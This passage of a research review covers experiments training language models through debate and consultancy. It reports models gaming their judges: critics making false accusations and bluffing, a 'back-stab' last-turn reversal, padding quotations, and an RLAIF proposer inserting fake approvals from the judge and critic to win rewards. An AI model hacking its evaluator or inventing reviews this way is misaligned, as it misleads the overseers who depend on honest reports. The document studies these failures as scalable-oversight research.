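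At the start of training, πθ equals πref, so Pθ is 0.50. To reach the target of about 0.80 for scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the model has to increase the ratio of the better opening's probability to the other's about 16-fold. Standard DPO uses only which opening scored higher, so its target would be 100% here, the same as for scores of 0.95 and 0.05. In trials, debaters trained with graded scores beat those trained with standard DPO.

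### Changes in judge accuracy

The model trained only by imitation won 31% of its debates against versions of the model from different stages of training. The fully trained model won 67%, and beat the imitation-trained model 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training, and the increase was statistically significant on both easier and harder questions. The debaters had learned from the judge's confidence rather than the correct answers, so this was the first evidence that rewarding a model for winning debates could make a fixed judge more accurate.

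The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted 36% of the imitation-trained consultant's answers and about 50% of the fully trained one's. But judge accuracy showed no clear trend. If it stayed at its average of 68%, the formula for assigned consultancy implies that training raised the judge's acceptance of true and false answers equally, from about 54% to 68% for true answers and from about 18% to 32% for false ones.

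This result is less alarming than that of Khan and colleagues, who found that the judge became less accurate when best-of-N made consultants more persuasive. The fine-tuned judge's greater scepticism is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two experiments also used different models and different ways of making them persuasive.

### Quotation, repetition and padding

Arnesen and colleagues looked for changes in the speeches that might explain these results. The fully trained debater used 96% more quoted words than the imitation-trained one. The fully trained consultant used 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant because the amount varied so much. Almost all (98%) of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

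Some of the debaters' quotations were padding, although more quotation should help a judge who can't read the story. One published debate is about a man who plans to propose to his girlfriend in a society where marriages can be temporary. One debater has to argue that he wanted her to live with him for a while, and the other that he wanted to marry her forever. The imitation-trained debaters find relevant quotations, then repeat the same few sentences until they reach the length limit. The fully trained debaters fill more of the space with quotations. In both of its speeches, the debater arguing for marriage quotes a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door. This passage has nothing to do with what he wanted to ask, but it would still be included if quoted words were counted as a measure of evidence.

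The other debater makes false accusations. In its opening speech, before it has seen anything from its opponent, it copies two real quotations and says after each that the opponent's quotation is not in the text. In its second speech, it says the same about a quotation that the checker has verified, then offers an identical "correction". The judge could see from the label that the quotation was real, so the false accusations may not have won any votes, but training had not eliminated them.

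Michael was asked whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to lie or manipulate. He said that researchers would have to rely on the other debater to point this out, and that judges could also enforce rules of good faith. In this case, the opponent saw the first false accusations before writing its second speech but didn't mention them.

The published consultancies are even more repetitive. In both, the fully trained consultant's second speech copies its first almost word for word, although it was instructed to add new material. In one, the consultant puts its evidence in ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags the checker recognises. If the researchers counted only tagged quotations, they would have undercounted how often consultants quoted once they stopped using the tags. In the other, the consultant uses the same line three times in one speech and attributes it to two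 different characters. A longer quotation in the same speech suggests that neither character said it. The checker still marks the line as verified because it confirms only that the words appear in the story.

These transcripts cover only two debate questions and two consultancy questions. Arnesen and colleagues picked the debate questions at random, so those examples are probably not cherry-picked, but we can't tell from them how common each tactic was.

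### Persuading a different judge

The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which they had not trained to judge. For debaters, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. For consultants, it was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters learned more generally useful arguments, while consultants learned what happened to convince the judge they trained against.

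The gap may have other causes. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with most consultants, which left it little room to favour the better ones. The consultants' win rates also varied less than the debaters', and noise affects a correlation more when there is less real variation. Debaters competed directly with each other, so a judge that was too trusting in general would not have favoured either side.

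Even the correlation of 0.98 shows only that the two judges agreed on which debaters were persuasive. Both judges were OpenAI models and might have shared some weaknesses. A better test would measure whether the trained debaters also made GPT-4o more accurate.

### What the replies contributed

In debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge hears the case for both answers, can compare them side by side, and sees each debater respond to the other. The debaters have also trained against an opponent. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, all using the same consultant, which was trained to convince the judge without an opponent.

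Single consultancy is the usual assigned version. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the results are averaged. For example, the judge might be 80% confident in the consultant defending the true answer and 60% confident in the one defending the false answer. In single consultancy, the judge would believe either consultant and be right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the true answer gets 80% from one evaluation and 40% from the other, which average to 60%, so the judge chooses correctly. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together.

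The table gives judge accuracy averaged over training. A question counts as easier if the imitation-trained debater picked the correct answer when given a choice, which it did 66% of the time.

| Method | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
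| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of debate's 9-percentage-point advantage over single consultancy came from reading both sides. Evaluating each side separately accounted for 4 points, and reading them together added another 3. That left 2 points for the replies and for training against an opponent. Debate was barely better than double consultancy on the easier questions, but 3.7 points better on the harder ones.

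Another experiment suggests that even these last few points didn't come from the replies. The researchers trained new debaters and consultants that gave only one speech each. Debaters can't reply to each other in a one-turn debate, so the judge sees the same format as in one-turn double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half of training, they were more accurate with the debaters, although the difference from the final version of the consultant was not significant. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates.

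Other studies found something similar. Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds, and their model judges did best after one or two. Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals made little difference in their debates, but they left open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

These results don't prove that replies are useless, because the debaters may have been bad at replying. In the second published debate, about how many times two characters meet, a judge could not learn much from either reply. One of the fully trained debaters spends its second speech repeating that the opponent's argument is flawed and that its own quotations prove its case, without quoting anything. The other denies that one of the meetings involved both characters, then quotes a sentence in which they are both present.

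People may also benefit more from replies than these judges did. Khan and colleagues studied the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest side had failed to respond adequately to its opponent in 26% of them. Poor choice of evidence was much more common, at 67%, and 13 of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

### Why training against an opponent might help

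Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes repetition and unsupported claims less rewarding. A speech that relies on them looks worse next to one with evidence, so the debater learns to provide evidence. The consultant never faces this comparison, so it can keep using tactics that work equally well for true and false answers. The one-turn experiment best supports this explanation because it changes how the models train while keeping the format the same for the judge.

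The repetition is weaker support, since it could be a side effect of the format. A consultant writing its second speech sees nothing new except its own first speech, which a small model may find easiest to copy, while a debater also has its opponent's speech to respond to. Without the second speech, judge accuracy rose as consultants became more persuasive, though the trend was too noisy to rule out chance.

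Quotation might also have produced the results without an opponent. If judges are more accurate when they see more of the story, any reward that increased useful quotation could have helped. Training a consultant with a bonus for new, relevant quotations would help test this, but Arnesen and colleagues didn't do so. Competition doesn't always increase quotation, since Anthropic's debaters competed with each other and did not quote more over time. They may have had less to gain from quoting more, because Claude 2 was stronger than Llama-3-8B and might have quoted enough from the start.

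The benefit of debate may also depend on the judge. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues generated debates about science and technology with Claude Opus 4.5, without training it to debate. They then gave the debates to several weaker models. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The judge in the 2024 experiment was trained on people's verdicts in debates about the same kind of stories. Without that training, it might not have gained 4 points.

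Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments. Their experiment probably would not have revealed such tactics, because each side gave only two short speeches and could often support its answer with a line from the story.

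## Reinforcement learning with open models

Arnesen and colleagues told their debaters which answers to defend. In 2026, a team at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, let the model write its own solutions and measured whether they became more accurate.

### Debates over competition mathematics

The questions came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model from Meta. It read the same problems as the debaters. In a second set of runs, the Qwen model was also the judge.

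The team compared four ways of training the proposer:

| Method | What the judge reads | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | – | Comparison with the known answer |
| Open consultancy | Solution | Judge's verdict |
| Two-turn debate | Solution, critique | Judge's verdict |
| Four-turn debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, critic's final response | Judge's verdict |

The debaters reasoned privately before the solution and the first critique. Each piece of reasoning and each turn could have at most 768 tokens (words or parts of words). A training step consisted of eight debates on each of 64 questions. The team estimated that 100 steps of four-turn debate would cost about $250.

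The team expected RLVR to do best and consultancy to do worst, since in consultancy a weak judge's mistakes would make the reward noisy and the consultant might learn to exploit them. With the Llama judge, proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose under all four methods. RLVR finished highest and consultancy lowest, as expected, with both kinds of debate in between. With the Qwen judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly before training began, so a critic had little to add.

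But the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent. By contrast, when the untrained critics studied by Elasky and colleagues helped a judge, it rejected about as many correct answers as before.

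### Harsh critiques and last-turn reversals

The team read transcripts to find out why the judge was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. It repeatedly called solutions inadequate, saying for instance that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". The team published the debates on 20 randomly chosen questions at six points in training.

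MATH problems ask for an answer, so a solution can be correct without being a complete proof. The critic could therefore complain that almost any solution lacked a complete proof, without finding an error or even following the mathematics. This tactic was probably easy to learn because every debate in a training step provides evidence about whether harsh language works, whereas only a few solutions will contain, say, a dropped minus sign for the critic to practise spotting.

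The critic's reward also favours this behaviour, because the critic wins only when the judge rejects the solution. Suppose 80 out of 100 solutions are correct. A critic that always admits when a solution is correct can win at most 20 debates. A critic that calls every solution wrong, and persuades the judge to reject half of the correct ones and all of the wrong ones, wins 60. If the proposer gets 90 right instead, the honest critic can win at most 10 debates, while the other still wins 55. Honesty therefore puts the critic at a greater disadvantage as the proposer improves.

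In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned to agree first and attack later. It opened by writing that "the proposal appears correct", then used its final turn to declare the same solution "INCORRECT". The team calls this the back-stab strategy. The judge gives its verdict only after the last turn, so the early agreement doesn't hurt the critic's case. The proposer has no objection to rebut until the critic's final turn, and by then it has no turns left. The agreement may also have made the critic look fair-minded, though the transcripts can't show whether this influenced the judge. The critic's forceful language seemed to sway the Llama judge, although a careful reader would probably distrust a critic that contradicted itself.

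The critic learned these tactics even though the debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth. The team suspects that prompts and starting weights will matter less as training goes on, because the rules of the debate determine which behaviour keeps earning reward. It saw the same kind of behaviour with both judges, although the more capable judge delayed it, and expects it with other models and tasks under the same rules.

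Before the team had a working training system, it tried a less demanding substitute called in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model's prompt includes the results of earlier attempts but its weights stay the same. These debaters reasoned explicitly about how to persuade the judge. The team thought this behavior was qualitatively different from what real training would produce.

### How a losing proposer can still improve

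Late in the four-turn run, the judge was likely to reject even correct solutions, yet the proposer kept getting more accurate. This is possible because training makes a solution more likely if it gets a higher reward than other solutions to the same question, even if that reward is low.

Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions to a problem, four of them correct. The critic persuades the judge to reject seven, and the one that survives is correct. If an accepted solution earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward:

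| Solutions | Reward | Reward minus average | Total for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, accepted | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| 3 correct, rejected | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 4 wrong, rejected | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The correct solutions have a combined score of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The update therefore favours correct solutions overall, although the proposer lost seven of its eight debates and three correct solutions became slightly less likely.

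More generally, if the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the expected combined score of the four correct solutions is

2 × (a − b)

Early in training, the judge might accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, for a score of 1.0. Once the critic has learned to bluff, the judge might accept 25% of correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.5. The proposer would then learn more slowly but in the same direction. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the score would be zero and the proposer would stop learning. Spurious critiques can therefore slow the proposer's learning even while its accuracy is rising.

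### Whether debate caused the improvement

The published curves come from a single random seed, with one training run per method and judge. The team says its other experiments gave consistent results, but it had not run a larger analysis. It also admits that it was partly aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from better prompts.

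The experiment also lacked a comparison with a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer trained, so it can't show whether training the critic helped the proposer or an ordinary critic would have worked just as well. Arcadia Alignment later published search experiments, also involving the team's mentor, Jacob Pfau, in which ordinary critiques worked about as well as the most effective ones. If this is also true in training, developers could get most of the benefit from a fixed critic, which could not learn to make spurious critiques.

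Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy, because the Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge solutions to them. They think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Such a tight limit makes the accuracy gains harder to interpret, because a model that runs out of tokens may improve just by learning to write shorter solutions, without gaining mathematical ability. This might help explain why accuracy rose under every method, including consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge remained much more accurate under debate than under consultancy on harder problems without this limit.

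### The advantage of speaking last

The critic spoke last in both debate formats. The team regards this as one of the two main causes of the spurious critiques; the other is that the critic has no incentive to be honest. A critic using the back-stab strategy exploits the last turn by saving its whole attack for it.

Speaking last can be a disadvantage with human judges. In the debates described in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they favoured the side they heard first, choosing the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and only 41% of the time when it spoke second. In a smaller group of debates, where the researchers had not tried to bias the judge, the figures were 75% and 32%. A model trained to persuade these judges would presumably learn to make its strongest attack early. The best order of turns may therefore depend on the judge, and developers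 can't assume that an order that works with a model judge will also work with people.

After Lennie Wells and Joan Velja presented the MATS research, a former high-school debater proposed borrowing rules from American policy debate. As *Suggestions for Improving Debate Protocols in AI Safety* (2026) explains, each side in policy debate first gives constructive speeches, which set out its arguments, and later gives rebuttals. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals, and judges know to ignore any they hear. The team defending the proposition speaks first and gives the last rebuttal because it has the burden of proof.

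Under these rules, a critic that had agreed with a solution couldn't condemn it for a new reason at the end, and the proposer would have the last word. But the judge would have to notice and disregard new arguments, and a judge that is easily swayed by emotional language might not do so. Giving the proposer the last word could also just shift the advantage to the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the proposer's closing rebuttals helped wrong Lean proofs win.

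Ethan Elasky, commenting on the proposal, suggested letting either debater give up some of its reward for another round, as the OpenAI team had done with human debaters. A proposer could then use the extra round to answer an outrageous accusation made at the end. Elasky and the MATS team also suggest simultaneous final statements, so that the critic can't see the proposer's last statement before writing its own. Elasky points out that both sides might still save their best arguments for the end, so he would also require debaters to raise objections at the first opportunity.

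David Africa, a former debating champion who has run some AI debate experiments, thinks human debate reveals more about how such rules fail than about how to fix them. Competitive debaters speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. Elasky similarly argues that the most competitive formats have degenerated into games in which debaters often don't discuss the official topic.

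### Penalising false accusations

As another remedy, the MATS team suggests heavily penalizing the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would give the critic a reason to be honest, but somebody has to decide whether the proposer is right. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer may learn to call every critique spurious, including accurate ones.

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method that relies on an outside check instead. When a model writes a biography of Michael Jackson, for example, a trained critic picks out one fact that is probably wrong, and an external validator checks it. The critic gains nothing by condemning the biography in general terms or by attacking a fact that turns out to be true. A date of birth is easier to check this way than a claim that a research plan has overlooked something important. The second kind of claim is closer to the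 work the MATS team wants to supervise, since the team hopes to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research.

Whether the critic's dishonesty matters depends partly on how the developer later uses the model. The MATS team notes that spurious critiques might be acceptable if people only ever use the proposer's solutions. Kenton and colleagues go further and compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the facts. In their view, a critic that lies is still doing its job, because only the proposer's first answer has to be honest.

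In self-play, the same weights produce both the solutions and the critiques, so habits learned in one role could carry over to the other. Africa worries that training a model to be an aggressive debater could encourage undesirable behaviour elsewhere. A developer could not tell whether this had happened from proposer or judge accuracy. They would have to test how honest the model was in ordinary use before and after training, which the MATS team left for later. To keep using the critic to check answers after training, a developer would also need it to stop attacking correct ones.

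The team doesn't know whether changes like these would produce robust rules or whether fixing one failure would lead to a subtler one. It has since started testing other formats, including debates that compare two solutions, and is looking for datasets that leave more room for improvement.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

The MATS debaters learned quickly, though some of what they learned was undesirable. The debaters in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) seem to have learned very little. The paper reports what Guan and Hou describe as the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate, in which the critic gives probabilities for the proposer's subclaims instead of choosing one to attack.

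Guan and Hou took their questions from the collection of long reading passages that Parrish and colleagues, among others, had used. A debate starts with the claim that a particular answer is correct and continues until it reaches a subclaim that is simple enough to check. A stronger commercial model then acts as an "oracle", checking the subclaim several times and ruling by majority vote. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model from Meta, but had separate weights. Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters.

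The prover's reward was meant to encourage it to find subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and to reach correct final answers. The estimator learned from the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(y − p)²

where p is its estimate and y is 1 if the oracle rules that the subclaim is true and 0 if it rules that it is false. Giving a true subclaim a 90% chance costs 0.01, and giving it a 10% chance costs 0.81. An estimate of 50% always costs 0.25.

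Guan and Hou's estimator learned by imitating the oracle's labels instead of from its contest with the prover. This departs significantly from the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the estimator's payoff is the reverse of the prover's. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether competition would produce a good estimator, but it could still show whether a prover learns to exploit a bad one.

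The estimator did not clearly improve. For the smallest model, its accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend. Its Brier score varied widely between iterations, though perhaps slightly less than in a comparison run without training. The untrained run had a few perfect scores, but only because the estimator failed to give a valid probability and there was nothing to score.

Guan and Hou print one debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, and both sides perform badly. The prover's first subclaim doesn't capture the original claim, and its second has no direct connection to the first. A ruling on the last subclaim would therefore reveal little about whether the original answer was correct. The estimator gives probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it has the passage in its prompt.

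### Degenerate strategies or a failure to learn

According to Guan and Hou's abstract, the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or end up in equilibria that convey no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the agents can learn in training. Their measurements don't support this description very well.

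The provers' rewards did not rise as training went on, and their behaviour did not move away from that of the original model. Both should have happened if a prover had learned to exploit the estimator. The smallest prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes, and the larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, remained almost flat for the smallest prover. Guan and Hou say that a prover with frozen weights would probably have behaved much the same.

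The published debate also doesn't look like an equilibrium, because the prover could have earned more by playing differently. Suppose the estimator gives a 50% chance to a subclaim that the passage clearly supports. Under the original protocol, a prover that says this estimate is too low gains 0.5 if the judge then rules that the subclaim is true. Any prover that can read the passage and write clear subclaims could therefore easily earn rewards against an estimator that is always near 50%. These provers didn't, which suggests that they couldn't do the task or hadn't had enough training to learn it.

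The 50% estimates don't require a strategic explanation either. If about half the subclaims are true and the estimator can't tell which, guessing 50% minimises its expected Brier penalty. A model with very little ability to judge the subclaims would therefore give the same estimates as one that had settled into an uninformative equilibrium.

Training may also have been too short. Guan and Hou updated the estimator at every iteration but the prover only at every fifth. With at most 100 iterations, the smallest prover received about 20 updates, each of which penalized it for moving away from its starting point. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In the MATS experiment, judge accuracy only began to fall sharply after 50 training steps, each based on 512 debates, so a similar tactic might not have had time to develop in Guan and Hou's runs.

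Guan and Hou argue that the failures are "structural rather than artifacts of scale", but elsewhere they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. They also note that nothing in the training directly rewarded the prover for writing relevant subclaims. Incoherent subclaims made the oracle's labels less reliable, which gave the estimator poor training data and the prover a nearly random reward. The mismatch they propose may well be real, since Lechner and colleagues showed that debaters can fail to learn a winning strategy even when one exists. But Guan and Hou's experiment can't show whether the failures came from that mismatch or from a model too weak for the game.

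It also can't show whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscated arguments. The debates were too shallow for long chains of dependent claims, and Guan and Hou did not build test questions with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They now propose testing the components in order. Researchers would first check that the oracle rules consistently on simple claims, and then that the prover can write relevant subclaims before any reinforcement learning. Next, they would train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable on new subclaims. Both sides would then train together and face questions designed to reveal obfuscation. If the prover still didn't learn despite reliable rewards and coherent subclaims, that would be much stronger evidence that the incentives themselves are hard to learn from.

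## Google DeepMind's experiment on debate and reward hacking

In the MATS runs, the proposer became more accurate while the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in which debate also improved the proposer, but the judge's verdicts stayed fairly reliable. A proposer trained without an opponent quickly learned to fool the same judge.

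### Models, problems and rewards

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already learned to imitate example responses. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. To check that the judge was weaker, they had it solve the problems itself, and it got 66.7% of the held-out ones right. The model in training started slightly below this score and soon exceeded it.

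The problems came from a private collection and were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The experiment used half for training and half for testing. Only the RLVR run used the correct answers to determine rewards.

The team compared RLAIF with two-turn debate (solution and critique) and three-turn debate, which added a rebuttal. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit didn't apply to the solution or to either side's private reasoning.

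The training program randomly picked which turn of each debate to train, so in two-turn debate about half of each batch trained solutions and half trained critiques. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its RLAIF value to keep the two-player training stable.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they told it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. In the other, they told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If this critic couldn't find an error, it was supposed to direct the judge to the part most worth checking and never suggest that the solution was correct.

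### Measuring the judge's performance

Kenton and colleagues calculate the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure they use to detect judge hacking, from four counts. True positives (TP) are correct answers that the judge accepts, and false negatives (FN) are correct answers that it rejects. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. Then

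MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose the proposer solves 75 of 100 problems correctly. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones:

(70 × 15 − 10 × 5) / √(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) = 1,000 / 1,732 = 0.58

Later the proposer has learned to make wrong answers convincing, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 22 of the wrong ones:

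(74 × 3 − 22 × 1) / √(96 × 75 × 25 × 4) = 200 / 849 = 0.24

Judge accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, while the coefficient falls by more than half.

### Peak accuracy

Under RLAIF, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. Proposer accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then declined. In two-turn debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

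| Training method | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Two-turn debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because the upper limit comes from one run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if RLVR had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The four debate runs also differed in their word limits, and one used a custom prompt, though their results were similar.

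The later decline probably matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Some of debate's stability might come from slower training. Debate's learning rate was a quarter of RLAIF's, and only half of each batch trained solutions, so each step probably changed the proposer much less than an RLAIF step did. A proposer that changes slowly will take longer to learn to fool the judge. An RLAIF run at the lower learning rate would have tested this, but the paper doesn't describe one.

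The best evidence against this explanation comes from matches between checkpoints. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers and critics from the same point in training and from points 5% of training apart. Later proposers beat the same critic more often than earlier ones did for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and accuracy also levelled off at around 40%. The debaters seem to have stabilised and not to have been still heading towards a collapse.

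These matches also make it unlikely that the debaters were cycling through the same tactics, with each new tactic beating the last until an old one worked again. If they had been, each new version would have kept beating its recent opponents throughout training.

### What the proposer learned without an opponent

Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge or the critic by inserting comments into its solution as if one of them had already reviewed and approved it. It did this in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

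In one published example, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumes that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 are left, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possibilities.

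But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or might type some of the other letters before letter 9 arrives. If k of the first seven letters are still untyped, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704. The proposer's argument omits these possibilities. It adds an imaginary review in which the critic, named Bob, "can't find flaws", and several in which the judge finds the logic clean. It then writes "Easy win" and "To be REWARDED". The real judge restates the argument and accepts it.

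During training, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so something in the proposer's solutions must have caused this. The judge may have copied a ready-made review instead of working through the problem.

This kind of trick also works on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues repeated the RLAIF and RLVR runs with a fifth of the training data. The reward on held-out problems fell considerably with RLVR, because the model had learned less mathematics that applied to new problems. It fell much less with RLAIF. They conclude that fooling a judge generalises more easily than solving problems, and warn that even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it everywhere.

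### What changed when a critic replied

The table compares the behaviours that Kenton and colleagues found late in training. It includes runs with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to keep its response under fifty words.

| Set-up | Proposer | Critic | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, standard judge | Impersonates the judge or critic, takes shortcuts, declares problems flawed | – | Repeats the proposer's steps and accepts unjustified claims |
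| Two-turn debate, standard judge | Does not impersonate anyone, still takes shortcuts, occasionally declares a problem flawed | Points out skipped steps, quibbles over wording, rarely concedes | Works through the solution and critique step by step |
| RLAIF, weakened judge | Impersonates others and comments on the verdict | – | Echoes the proposer |
| Two-turn debate, weakened judge | Much as with the standard judge | Invents quotations, says the proposer misread the problem, uses bold and capitals | Easily swayed by the critic |
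| Three-turn debate, weakened judge | Solves as before, then rebuts with capitals and accusations | Much as in two-turn debate | Gives short responses but focuses on the mathematics |

The impersonation probably disappeared because a made-up concession by the critic is not much use when the judge goes on to read the real critic's attack. But Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which hacking behaviours debate prevents, or why. They found the behaviours through a partly automated reading of transcripts, and they give a frequency only for impersonation.

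The critic's most useful strategy was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. In one example, the proposer had to minimise a product and assumed that a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62. The critic, limited to 100 words, correctly replied that at this value the relevant cubic equation has only one real root, whereas the problem needs three. The judge ruled against the proposer, whose answer of about 15.86 was slightly below the true minimum of 15.97.

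The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex. This rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes won one or two. A critic that wins one vote earns a reward of 0.125, while one that concedes a correct solution often earns nothing. Critics conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. This happened even under the "Honest Broker" instructions, and critics ended up behaving the same way under either set of instructions.

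With the standard judge, attacks on correct solutions often failed. In another example, the proposer correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic called the solution wrong and accused the proposer of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked that case, found that the proposer had handled it properly, and accepted the solution. The critic had missed the one debatable point, which is whether −2, 0, 0 counts as a geometric sequence.

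### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias toward longer text.

The critic also has an advantage whatever the length of its critique. It can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection in advance, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the experiment. Longer critiques increase this advantage, because the critic can make more accusations and the judge has to check each one.

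A proposer that loses every debate stops learning, which would explain why accuracy stopped rising but not why it collapsed. It may have collapsed because the proposer and critic share weights. Training on critiques keeps changing the model, while the proposer's rewards no longer train it to solve problems correctly.

The word limit could make the judge miss errors that a longer critique would have exposed. A hundred words are enough to point out a dropped minus sign but may not be enough to explain a subtle gap in a long argument. Critics also still tried to win by sounding forceful. With a 150-word limit, they used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though proposer accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues describe critics using capitals and insisting that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

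The researchers think debate training with current models and rules will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They would prefer a less blunt restriction and suggest trying other debate formats, stronger judges, or rules in the judge's instructions.

### Adding a rebuttal

With the weakened judge, the proposer was most accurate in three-turn debate and least accurate under RLAIF. The methods ranked in the same order for how well the judge's coefficient held up. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal. This difference fits the idea that a judge depends more on what the debaters say when it can't solve the problem itself.

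The rebuttal made up for much of the judge's weakness. Three-turn debate with the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as two-turn debate with the standard judge. The judge's coefficient was lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, though a lower level slows learning.

The rebuttals were not admirable. In the published example, the proposer correctly solves the equation xʸ = yˣ with y = ¾x. The critic asks the judge to examine one derivative carefully but doesn't say what is wrong with it. The proposer replies that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and that the critique is "baseless", and the judge accepts the solution. Kenton and colleagues call the critique a bluff, though it closely matches what one set of instructions tells a critic to do when it can't find an error. The critique is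 also weak, so the example doesn't show whether a rebuttal would protect the judge from an invented quotation.

### Telling the debaters to mislead

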